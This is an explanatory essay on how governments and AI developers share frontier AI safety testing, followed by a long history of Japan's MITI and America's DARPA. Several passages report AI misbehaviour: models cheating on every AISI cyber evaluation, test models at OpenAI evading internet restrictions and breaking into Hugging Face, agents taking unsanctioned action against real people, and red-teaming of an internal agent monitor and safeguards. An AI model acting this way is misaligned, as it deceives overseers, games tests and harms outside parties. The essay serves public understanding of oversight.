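# How governments and AI developers can work together on safety testing: models of state involvement

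## What safety testing needs from a government and from a developer

Safety testing of frontier AI is the search for dangerous abilities and behaviour in models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies, known as developers or labs, train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They have the models and most of the knowledge about them. Governments have a public mandate, the power to make law, and secret information about weapons and hostile states that affects which abilities count as dangerous. Good testing draws on what both have, so governments and developers need a settled way to work together.

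Political economists have spent decades studying a related problem, which is how a state should deal with firms when it wants a new technology developed. Their models range from a central bureaucracy that picks the goal and directs firms towards it, to dispersed officials with technical training who work closely with firms and researchers. But these models describe how states promote technology, whereas a safety tester must be ready to report bad results to the people who gave it access.

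The two public testing bodies that matter most here have both changed their names. The British one began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers made permanent in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks.

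President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its role appeared much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order changed only the vocabulary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that researchers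 reserve that term for systems better than people at every conceivable task.

### What an evaluation does

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The quickest way to test ability is to give a model hundreds of questions and have software mark the answers, a technique AISI wrote about in 2024. A harder test uses a cyber range, a mock computer network on which the model has to carry out a long attack step by step. AISI ran seven models on two ranges it had built. Evaluators test what a model tends to do by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. AISI has used this method to check whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Evaluators test what users can make a model do by attacking its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that lead it to refuse harmful requests.

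The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early evaluations: abilities that help criminals and other malicious actors, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Loss of control means a model becomes able to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their intervention.

Evaluators need to interpret test results carefully. If a model fails a task, they may have stopped it too soon. AISI found that measured capability changed when it raised the cap on how much computing an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) could use on a task. A success can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The UK government allowed for such limits from the start, saying that the institute would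 not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

### Before release, after release and inside the company

Pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before it reaches the public, is attractive because the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. This matters most for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Evaluators cannot always test a model before release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and CAISI assessed it afterwards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

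Testing after release can use evidence that does not exist earlier, such as usage data and incident reports. Some harms, like a slow effect on elections, are hard to detect any other way. The drawback is that people already have the model by then.

Neither kind covers models that a company uses only for its own work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call a developer's use of models in its own research, development and operations "internal AI use". They argue that its danger depends on the company's monitoring, permissions and containment as much as on the model. Their main example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when models under internal test got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A rule requiring tests before release would not have covered those models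 until OpenAI planned to release them.

### What each side brings

The developer has the model and can supply unreleased versions without safeguards. It also has the logs of what the model did, the computers that run it, and the staff who trained it and first noticed its unusual behavior. Developers do test their own models. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, with no common quality standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results.

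Secret knowledge is the hardest government contribution to replace. Whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would help a real attacker depends on what such attackers already know and where they get stuck, and much of that information is classified. The UK government has even said that only governments can run national security evaluations. In the United States, CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

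A government body also has no product to sell, and it can pass information between rival developers. UK government officials saw this as a job for AISI because competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what firms tell one another directly. Legal authority is another major advantage of governments, but their testing institutes may not have it; AISI, for example, is not a regulator.

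### How deep access goes

The shallowest form of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. Evaluators need little help from the developer, but they can test only the finished model with its safeguards in place, and only after release.

Early access lets evaluators run the same kind of test before release. They usually work through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer now decides when the test starts, how long it lasts and which version the evaluators get.

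Testers also need access to a model without safeguards, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be capable of giving detailed answers. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Officials can then see what capabilities an attacker would gain by breaking the safeguards. This scenario is realistic, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated method of breaking even the best-defended systems.

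Access can extend beyond the model to internal documents. Past assessments, agent logs and incident reports let evaluators compare a company's claims with what its staff recorded. The deepest access is on site, where evaluators can also question staff and examine live systems. Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for work by independent evaluators with this employee-like access. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

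Deeper access does not always include the shallower kinds. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, later worked on site at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, yet they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues name the exposure of trade secrets, damage to the company's reputation and legal position, and the demands on staff time. But they also expect on-site work to be safer than remote work for the most sensitive systems, because the developer can control it physically.

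### Targets and capacity

To divide safety testing between them, a government and a developer have to settle two questions. The first is who knows which danger, capability or threshold to test for, and whether they know it in advance. The second is who can run the test and who can act on the result, which depends on expertise, staff, computing power, access and legal authority.

Some dangers are fairly clear before testing begins. Experts can list the difficult steps in making a chemical weapon, build a test around them and give it to each new model. For other dangers, nobody has such a list. A British minister told Parliament on 24 February 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). CAISI, by contrast, has instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable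 risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it favours risks that somebody has already thought to look for.

Politics also affects what gets tested. Bias was on the British list in 2023, but in February 2025 the UK government announced that the institute would not focus on it, even as the minister in charge said that the work would not change. No single group has all the knowledge needed to choose what to test. Intelligence officers know what attackers want, while a developer's engineers may be the only people who have seen a new model behave strangely.

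Britain's AISI has far more capacity than the American CAISI. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one because it counts a loan that raises CAISI's funding to about $15 million for 2026. It also puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

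Safety testing needs more than money and staff. Evaluators need secure facilities because testing can itself do damage. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators also need authority, which technical skill alone does not give them. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but adds that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. CAISI had the expertise to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but it played only a peripheral part in the administration's decision to impose export controls on them.

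### Embedded autonomy and capture

Officials who test frontier models have to work closely with developers, but that closeness can compromise their independence. In 1995, the sociologist Peter Evans introduced the term "embedded autonomy" for the condition they need. Officials with embedded autonomy have steady ties to firms, through which they learn what is going on and renegotiate goals, but can still act against the firms' wishes. Evans was writing about industrial development, but Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* notes that writers on both centralised and networked states treat embedded autonomy as a condition of success. In testing, autonomy would mean that officials can report a damaging result or press for a delay without losing their access.

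A public body is captured when it loses its autonomy and comes to serve the firms it deals with. This can happen without bribery. If a developer can end their access, evaluators may soften a report without being asked. They may also rely on the developer's own account of what is worth testing, or hope to work for the developer one day.

Ties alone are poor evidence of capture. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the Prime Minister on AI, while its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Without such people, the institute would understand much less. How officials behave when the evidence conflicts with what a company wants matters more, and outsiders can judge that only if they see some of the results.

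Pressure on a testing body can also come through the government. In November 2026, two unnamed former officials told ABC News that CAISSI staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would mute findings in deference to the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. The White House's explanation, reported in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These reports don't establish that the industry has captured the centre, but a testing body's independence from companies is of little use if the companies can get what they want from its superiors.

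### Four ways to divide the work

Under central direction, a government authority sets the target and decides the consequences of the result. It needs to understand the danger well enough to define it in writing, as US officials have tried to do for cyber capability with a classified threshold under Executive Order 14409. A networked partnership relies on expert officials who work alongside developers and revise the targets as they learn. The voluntary testing agreements of AISI and CAISI come closest to this model, and a developer can withdraw from them.

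Legally required outside testing takes away that freedom and gives the work to an independent body. Charnock and colleagues report, for example, that Illinois passed a law requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, although the audit covers compliance with the law and need not include new tests of the model. State ownership is the most extreme form of central direction. A government that owned the developer would have all its logs and models and could stop any release, but it would be examining its own product and would still need to know what to look for.

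## Centralised direction: the developmental bureaucracy

The best-known account of central direction concerns Japan after the Second World War. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued that nobody could explain the speed and form of the country's growth without the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). He treated MITI as the leading state actor in the economy, but not the only important one, and added that the state did not always prevail.

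Political economists call a state that directs firms from the centre in this way a developmental bureaucratic state. Its central body is usually called a "pilot agency", and 1cademy's *Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI)*, an economics teaching note, treats MITI as the archetype. The word "bureaucratic" distinguishes this kind of state from the developmental network state, whose officials are dispersed and which the sociologist Fred Block found in the United States. *Revisiting the Hidden Developmental State* (Block, Keller and Negoita, 2024) returns to his 2008 argument that the US government had built a "hidden developmental state" to help move technologies from the laboratory to the market.

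Many governments give subsidies without directing the recipients. In *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), the economist Alice Amsden argued that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan required firms to meet performance standards in exchange for subsidies. She wrote that all the states that had turned raw-material economies into industrial ones had disciplined labour, but these three had also disciplined business. Her later *Speeding Up* lists development banking and "selective seclusion" (opening some markets to foreigners while keeping others closed) among the functions of the developmental state.

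### How MITI built up an industry

The car industry shows the method from start to finish. *Development state evolving* (Okazaki, 2017) describes how the Japanese government worried about exports in the early 1950s, because Japan had lost its colonial markets and poorer Asian countries had begun to make their own cotton goods. Officials concluded that Japan should export heavy industrial goods instead, and a 1955 cabinet plan named steel and machinery as future export industries. MITI counted cars as machinery and wanted to promote them, but the transport ministry preferred imported cars, and the Bank of Japan doubted that Japan had a comparative advantage in making its own.

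Once MITI had chosen an industry, it set goals. Under a 1956 law it wrote a plan for cost reduction and investment for each product on a list that included machine tools, gears and car parts. Firms covered by a plan could get cheap loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank, tax relief and an exemption from antitrust law. The loans mattered because private long-term credit was scarce. In the 1950s the bank lent more long-term money than all the private banks together. The tax relief let firms write off new equipment early, which delayed their tax bills. With interest rates around 10 per cent, that delay was worth a good deal.

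MITI's most powerful tool was its control over foreign currency. A law of December 1949 put all foreign currency under government control, so a firm that wanted to import a machine or a raw material needed an allocation. For most imports in the 1950s, MITI set a budget for each type of good and divided it among individual firms. Since imports were scarce, an allocation was worth money in itself, and MITI tied its size to how much a firm exported or invested. Currency limits could also keep out foreign competitors. In 1954 the government cut the currency available for imported cars, and imports fell sharply. MITI had already restricted foreign investment in car-making, which gave foreign companies more reason to license their technology to Japanese ones. Nissan licensed technology from Austin, and Hino from Renault.

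Tying currency to exports also solved much of the monitoring problem. Foreign customers decided how much a firm exported, so the firm could not improve its figures by persuading an official that it was doing well.

Withdrawing support was harder. MITI removed protection from successful industries on a timetable. A 1960 cabinet plan sorted 104 goods by how soon import controls on them would end, with ordinary steel to be freed promptly and small cars some time after three years. MITI protected passenger cars until October 1965, by which time Japan was already exporting them. But it kept the national production target for coal at 55 million tons until 1966, although heavy oil had become substantially cheaper than coal in 1958, when a public corporation was already buying up inefficient mines to close them. Coal mining had employed about 322,000 people in 1953, and the ministry saw coal as a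 domestic resource that saved foreign currency. Amsden's account of discipline fits exporters competing for currency much better than it fits the mines.

### A target that others have already reached

MITI could set technical goals with some confidence because foreign firms had usually met them already, and the model of centralised direction assumes that such a precedent exists. In December 1966, for example, MITI launched a project to build a computer that would outperform IBM's System/360 by 1971, and put 10 billion yen into it over five years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). Officials knew from IBM's machine that such a computer was possible, and they could measure their own against it.

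A foreign example shows only that something can be done, not whether another country should do it, or how. MITI was right about cars when the Bank of Japan had doubts, but it was slow to accept that oil would replace coal. It also misjudged how the car industry should be organised. A 1961 plan drawn up under MITI would have sorted car makers into three groups, for mass production, small cars and special cars. A bill sent to the Diet, Japan's parliament, in May 1963 would have given MITI power to push through mergers and cooperation in cars and several other industries. The finance ministry, the banks and the largest opposition party did not support the bill, and the Diet rejected it. The car industry became an exporter without the consolidation MITI had thought it needed.

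Okazaki concludes more broadly from such cases that industrial policy did help Japan to become a rich country, but he credits the interaction between MITI and other bodies that restrained its attempts to intervene too much. If he is right, MITI was most effective when other bodies were strong enough to refuse it.

### Levers that firms cannot do without

The model's premise about capacity is that a cohesive, expert bureaucracy controls something firms need. MITI met the first condition, cohesion and expertise, fairly well. Yang, in *Notes on Japanese Political Economy*, draws from Johnson's book the lesson that the Japanese bureaucracy's power came from its talented staff and freedom to act. MITI also had its own Electrotechnical Laboratory, whose researchers could judge technical work for themselves.

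The second half did not last as long. The International Monetary Fund and Japan's trading partners objected to the currency controls in 1959, and the government abolished the foreign exchange budget in April 1964. Tax breaks shrank as well. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that Japan used them widely in the 1950s and 1960s but calls their role "clearly marginal" by 1982. It adds that Japan's government did less to fund private research than the government of any other major industrial country. This is a fair objection to explaining Japan's high-technology industries of the 1980s by state money, but it does not apply to the 1950s, when a firm often could not import a machine without MITI's consent.

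MITI could not always make firms cooperate, even when they obeyed it. In 1971 it forced six computer makers into three pairs to compete with a new series of IBM machines. Sakakibara (1983) reports in *From Imitation to Innovation* that the partners kept competing with each other, and that relations between Hitachi and Fujitsu were especially bad. Scott Callon found the same problem in a later supercomputer project that he studied for his book *Divided Sun*. According to MIT Technology Review's review of the book, *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), NEC and Hitachi engineers who came to work at a Fujitsu site could not take the bus from the station, in case they overheard trade secrets. Fujitsu also would not give them the detailed information about an existing product that the project required.

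### The VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

Two research projects under MITI show how much success depended on the target. The earlier one was on very large scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, the next generation of computer chips. In 1975 the Japanese industry heard rumours that IBM was planning a "future system", a new kind of computer built around such chips, for 1980 at the latest. Sakakibara lists these rumours among the reasons for the project's success, because they gave everyone the same goal and deadline from the start.

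The project ran for four years and cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which 30 billion was interest-free government loans. METI, MITI's successor, gives the figures as 73 billion and 29 billion. Five rival companies took part: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from these firms, worked in a joint laboratory under Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from MITI's laboratory who had picked them. They worked only on "common and basic" technology, such as ways to draw finer lines on silicon. Separate groups of the companies ran two other laboratories for work closer to products.

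The joint laboratory was difficult to set up. According to Sakakibara, it was the idea of politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, and MITI itself was sceptical. The companies wanted unconditional subsidies and agreed to the laboratory only because they could not get the money otherwise. They then argued for about half a year over where to put it and for about a year over what it should study.

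By March 1980 the researchers had built three kinds of equipment that used electron beams to draw lines of one micrometre or less. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, and 16 per cent of them named inventors from different companies, a modest share but more than the early hostility would have suggested. Foreign manufacturers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80 per cent in the project's first years to about 50 per cent in 1980. METI goes further and credits the project with the rise in Japan's share of the world chip market from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988.

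That last claim is hard to accept as it stands, since a great deal else happened in those thirteen years. By METI's own figures, government subsidies to the five companies and the project were no more than 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of sales, and the head of Texas Instruments said at the time that his firm could afford such a research budget alone. But the five companies made many things besides chips, and the project's yearly budget was two or three times what they might have spent between them on chip research. Callon, who is generally critical of MITI, accepts VLSI as a partial success. He thinks the companies were willing to put their differences aside for a while because they were short of money and afraid of IBM.

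The state of the technology helped too. By the mid-1970s scientists had already proposed most of the promising methods, such as electron beams and X-rays in place of light. The remaining work was to check them one after another, a job well suited to a laboratory with 100 people and a fixed deadline.

### The Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

With the Fifth Generation project, MITI wanted to leap past American computing rather than catch up with an IBM machine. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the public heard about machines that would think, talk and respond to speech. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project's annual spending was well under half that of the VLSI project.

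The planners had to guess what computers would look like in ten years. They bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They also bet on special hardware with many processors that would draw these conclusions in parallel. Both choices were reasonable at the time. American AI researchers also believed that general-purpose machines would be too slow, and in the early 1980s sales were booming at American companies that sold specialised AI computers.

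The project hit its main measurable target. David Warren, a computer scientist, writes in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the project's central aim was to build a machine that could make more than 100 million logical inferences per second. When the project began, the best systems for Prolog, the leading logic programming language, managed about 40,000. Warren calls the result "quite remarkable", but says it mattered less than the planners had hoped because ordinary processors had improved so quickly. They already equalled or beat the project's earlier machines, and he thought commercial computers with several processors might come close to the final one if someone adapted the software to run on them.

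The companies had noticed this much earlier. When cheap general-purpose workstations began to win the market, firms in the project wanted to shift their research towards them. Callon reports that officials stuck to the original plan, partly because the finance ministry wanted to see "something in metal" for its money and partly because futuristic research did not alarm the Americans. By June 1992, the project was ending without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone.

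On paper, the plan allowed for changes. *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the project's own account, describes three stages, each planned in detail at the end of the one before, with a budget that depended on results. Warren nevertheless found the programme inflexible and blamed its fixed length, phases, milestones and hardware deliverables. Both accounts can be true, because reviewers at the end of each stage could check whether the work was on schedule without considering whether anyone still needed the machine.

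How badly the project failed depends on its purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that it was basic research for the benefit of the international community and that MITI never meant it to make Japanese industry more competitive. Warren judged it a considerable scientific success because it had stimulated research around the world. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that it spread knowledge well but doubted that it could be a model for later projects. This is a reasonable defence of the project's science, but it doesn't show that a ministry can pick the winning technology ten years ahead.

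The two projects differed in more than their targets, which limits what the comparison can show. The Fifth Generation project lasted more than twice as long, had less money per year and, as far as Warren knew, could not choose most of its own staff. But Callon's account of the dispute over workstations is direct evidence about the target. The companies had new information that the goal was out of date, but the officials who controlled the plan had their own reasons to keep it.

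### Direction or consensus?

Some scholars of Japan, including two cited by Fuchs, think "central direction" misdescribes what MITI did. Daniel Okimoto's *Between MITI and the Market* (1989) stressed the government's work in building consensus with companies and setting out a long-term vision for new technologies. Martin Fransman described the government's role as a remedy for "bounded vision", by which he meant that every organisation learns mostly from its own daily business and looks mainly for what serves its own aims. A company knows its customers and its next product, while a ministry knows the whole industry but little of the engineering, so each can fill gaps in the other's knowledge when they work together.

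The history of both projects strongly supports this view. In the VLSI project, vice presidents and managing directors of the five companies sat on the committee that made the final decisions. The project's managing director, a retired MITI official named Masato Nebashi, left the research to Tarui and spent much of his time drinking with the researchers to hear their complaints. Even the Fifth Generation plan came out of wide consultation. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the project's most valuable part, because it gathered leading Japanese experts, collected the best information from abroad and built a consensus about the future. The planners still chose the wrong hardware, so consultation doesn't guarantee a good target. The project also lacked a way for the companies to reopen the question later.

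Okimoto's and Fransman's accounts are consistent with MITI having had some power. The VLSI companies negotiated about nearly everything, but they did so inside a laboratory they had not wanted and had joined to get government money. They reached consensus more easily because refusing would have been expensive.

The developmental bureaucratic state is therefore best treated as an ideal type, a deliberate simplification that helps to sort real cases but fits none exactly. It is still useful for showing what an agency must know and control to direct firms by itself. But Japan never tried command without consultation for long, so its success is not evidence that this approach works. Anyone who wants to borrow from MITI needs to adopt its committees and debates as well as its powers to direct firms.

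### What the model would require of AI testing

A testing system of this kind would need a central body that could specify the dangerous capability before testing began. It could do so for chemical weapons, where experts already know the difficult steps. Once one developer's model has carried out a new kind of cyber-attack, officials can also describe that attack and check every later model for it. The leading model then gives testers a known target, as IBM's computers did for MITI. Specifying a target for the leading model itself is much harder, because it may be dangerous in a way that neither people nor earlier models have shown.

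The central body would also have to measure the capability and keep checking whether the measure was still useful. The Fifth Generation engineers reached 100 million inferences per second after the number had lost most of its importance. An AI model could likewise stay below an official threshold while becoming dangerous in a way the test did not cover. MITI could judge car makers by their export sales, which reflected customers' choices, but a testing body has to build its own measure and may not learn that it was poor until after an accident.

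Finally, the body would need to be able to withhold something that developers could not easily do without, most obviously permission to release a model, but also government contracts, public computing power or export licences. MITI had the most power over firms when they could get foreign currency nowhere else. A developer with plenty of private money and its own data centres would have little reason to fear losing a subsidy. Control over legal permission would give the body more power, but it would not secure everything that testers need. In 1971, computer makers joined the groups that MITI had chosen for them but kept their secrets. Similarly, a developer could hand over its model on time but withhold the logs and staff knowledge that officials would need to understand the results.

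## Networked hands-on partnership: the developmental network state and DARPA

During the 1990s Ireland built up a software industry with a lot of help from the state, although no Irish ministry had anything like MITI's control over foreign currency. The sociologist Seán Ó Riain explained how in *The Politics of High-Tech Growth* (2004), and called Ireland a developmental network state. Its officials helped local engineers and firms form networks, and connected them with multinationals so that Irish firms could learn from those companies and sell to them. One agency attracted foreign companies while another gave grants and advice to Irish-owned ones. Each had close ties to its own set of firms, and no central body directed the industry as a whole.

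A state like this gets its influence from knowing people, which suits an industry of small firms whose needs keep changing. But Ireland was largely catching up with richer countries, as were several other cases Fuchs identifies in the research on networked states, so it provides little evidence about technology that nobody has made yet. The Irish arrangement also proved less durable than its success suggested. A 2011 chapter by Ó Riain describes Ireland's move from a developmental network state to what he called "market managerialism".

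### The hidden developmental state in the United States

The United States is the usual example for the frontier of technology, which is surprising given how often its politicians praise free markets. Block (2008), in *Swimming Against the Current*, argued that the country's "hidden developmental state" had grown greatly during the same thirty years in which free-market ideas dominated American politics. He called it hidden because party politics kept it out of mainstream public debate, and he thought this invisibility put its future effectiveness very much in doubt.

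Block divided the work of a developmental network state into four tasks. In one of these, targeted resourcing, officials choose an important technical problem and fund the groups with the most promising ideas for solving it. The Pentagon's research agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), did this in the 1960s when it funded work on detecting nuclear tests.

Opening windows means creating places where scientists and companies can bring proposals and ask for money, because officials accept that they will not think of everything themselves. The Advanced Technology Program, which NIST used to run, was one of these windows. It shared the cost of risky early research that companies had proposed.

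Brokering means bringing together people who would not otherwise meet, such as researchers from different fields, or inventors and possible customers. Fuchs gives an example from the mid-1990s, when a DARPA official was discussing carbon nanotubes with Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia National Laboratories. They called Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, and he arrived within two days. Charles Lieber came from Harvard. According to Fuchs, no two of the three scientists had written a paper together before.

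Facilitation means removing practical obstacles, such as a missing technical standard or a lack of equipment. From the late 1970s, DARPA supported "silicon foundries", which made chips for designers without easy access to an expensive factory.

The four tasks describe what officials do, but they do not explain why some agencies do it well and others badly. *Beyond Embedded Autonomy* (Block and Negoita, 2016) addresses that question by looking for the conditions inside developmental states that let an agency draw private firms into developing key technologies. Isaias Albertin de Moraes includes two of the tasks, targeted resourcing and opening windows, among the mechanisms of a developmental network state he proposes for Brazil.

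Block and colleagues returned to the American case in 2024 and found that the apparatus had become more elaborate over fifteen years, with more programmes at federal, state and local level. Laws passed in the first two years of the Biden administration had added considerable new funding. Most voters still did not know the apparatus existed, so the programmes had fared better without public awareness than the 2008 article might have led readers to expect. Growth is a poor measure of effectiveness, though, and programmes that few voters know about have few defenders if a government decides to cut them.

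### DARPA and its programme managers

Scholars of the American network state usually treat DARPA as its pioneer. President Eisenhower founded the agency, at first called ARPA, in February 1958 in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and told it to prevent further technological surprises. Many people blamed rivalry between the American armed services for the Soviets launching a satellite first, so ARPA was separate from all of them. By 1960 it had handed its space work to NASA and the services and needed a new purpose. It took on military ideas that nobody else would or could develop, developed them to proof of concept, and then tried to pass them to someone who would make or use the result.

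Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering who became director in 1961, gave the agency much of its later character. He largely let office directors and programme managers, the officials who choose and oversee particular projects, run the research. They could accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without competition, commit money several years ahead, and use funds that did not expire at the end of the budget year. The agency relied on existing defence laboratories and contractors instead of building its own laboratories, and it borrowed scientists and engineers from universities and industry. Even in 2010 it had little more than 100 staff and a budget of about $3 billion.

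Several other parts of the US government, including the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, have since set up their own "ARPAs". But it is hard to say what they should copy, because DARPA has changed its methods about once a decade. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, required anyone proposing a project to state how they would measure success and what "mid-term exams" the project would face. In the late 1980s, Congress channeled $100 million a year through DARPA to SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen American semiconductor companies. This was a response to Japan's chip industry, and it resembled MITI's VLSI project more than Ruina's support for basic science.

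To find out whether anything had lasted through all these changes, Erica Fuchs examined the years 1992 to 2008 at DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office. Tony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, and his reforms led critics to say that the old DARPA was dead.

Her main evidence is about fifty interviews she conducted between September 2006 and October 2008. She spoke to officials from before and after Tether's appointment, university professors, start-up founders, and people at five established microprocessor makers (Intel, AMD, IBM, HP and Sun). She asked each for a complete list of publications and patents to check who had formally worked with whom. She also read DARPA's archives, went to industry conferences and spent three hours watching a funded team at work.

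She followed four technologies that might keep computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's Law, the industry's expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. In the mid-1990s, DARPA funded silicon-germanium (silicon with some germanium mixed in) and strained silicon (silicon whose crystal has been stretched so that electrons move through it more easily), and both later went into mainstream production. The other two, three-dimensional packaging (stacking chips) and integrated photonics (moving data by light), received funding under Tether and were still unproven when she wrote.

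Because of this selection, the study is good evidence of how programme managers work but poor evidence of how often they succeed. Both of the 1990s technologies succeeded. Fuchs left it to later research to find out what managers do with technologies that nobody takes up.

### How silicon-germanium got its backing

Fuchs identified five processes by which programme managers influenced technology in the 1990s, and the silicon-germanium case shows how they fitted together.

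A DARPA manager first had to identify a direction. Senior officers stationed in DARPA's building explained what the military needed, and managers visited bases around the country during the year. Managers then looked for research that might help. They did some of this at formal events, such as the Defense Sciences Research Council's summer conference, where leading scientists heard about the military's main problems and suggested technical solutions. They did much of it by talking to researchers about their current work.

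Silicon-germanium came to DARPA through such conversations. Eugene Fitzgerald, a materials scientist at MIT and founder of the company AmberWave, showed one programme manager that it was possible. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, then visited with a graph of how the material's band gap changed with the proportion of germanium. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, so adjusting it changes how a chip behaves. Woo's graph had only two points. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for another. Woo faxed him a new chart the next day and received a small grant.

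At about the same time, the manager called Bernard Meyerson, a senior researcher at IBM, and asked if he had noticed this relationship. Meyerson replied that IBM had been looking at the same thing and had some ideas of its own. The manager gave IBM roughly $2 million. Fuchs calls this process "seeding common themes." The manager noticed that people in separate institutions were working on the same idea and paid all of them to go further, without having to invent anything himself or put the researchers in one laboratory.

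He may have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing. Fuchs draws on research by Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby, who found that "star scientists", the most productive people in a new field, guard their discoveries closely in the early years and mostly collaborate within their own institutions. Fuchs reports that Fitzgerald and Meyerson had both published on silicon-germanium since 1986, but she found no paper or patent they shared.

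DARPA weakened this secrecy by requiring the researchers it funded to present their work to each other at workshops, although companies could give proprietary details to the programme manager alone. This was how DARPA built a community, the next of the five processes. Fitzgerald and Meyerson, for example, presented to each other. The workshops may also have led to closer collaboration in some cases. Woo received a faculty award from IBM in 1998, and Fuchs cautiously suggests that his DARPA funding helped him form his relationship with the company.

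DARPA's support then began to influence how others spent their money. One programme manager told Fuchs that the agency's contribution "was the validation for IBM to spend their own money". DARPA had to go back to Intel three or four times to insist that a project was important before the matter reached the board and Intel set up a division for it. A professor said that the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, was more willing to support an idea once DARPA had paid for the early work and the researcher had published a paper or two.

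The last process was ending support. Managers from this period stressed that DARPA's role was not to sustain a technology permanently. One said the tipping point came when IBM saw enough value in the work to invest in it.

Most of this persuasive account comes from officials who had reason to be proud of their role. IBM was already working on silicon-germanium when DARPA called, and Meyerson had been publishing on it for years. The company might well have gone ahead without DARPA, though perhaps more slowly. The manager who spoke of validation did not say which IBM project he meant, at least in the words Fuchs quotes. Her evidence best supports a more modest claim, that an official with a little money and many contacts could spot a shared idea early and get the people who had it to talk to each other.

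### What Tony Tether changed

Tether became director in June 2001 with instructions from the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, to make DARPA an "entrepreneurial hotbed" that served the military. The attacks of 11 September followed less than three months later, and then the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Tether wanted research to reach soldiers sooner. DARPA's total funding stayed constant, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. The agency also classified more of its research and tightened its limits on foreign participants.

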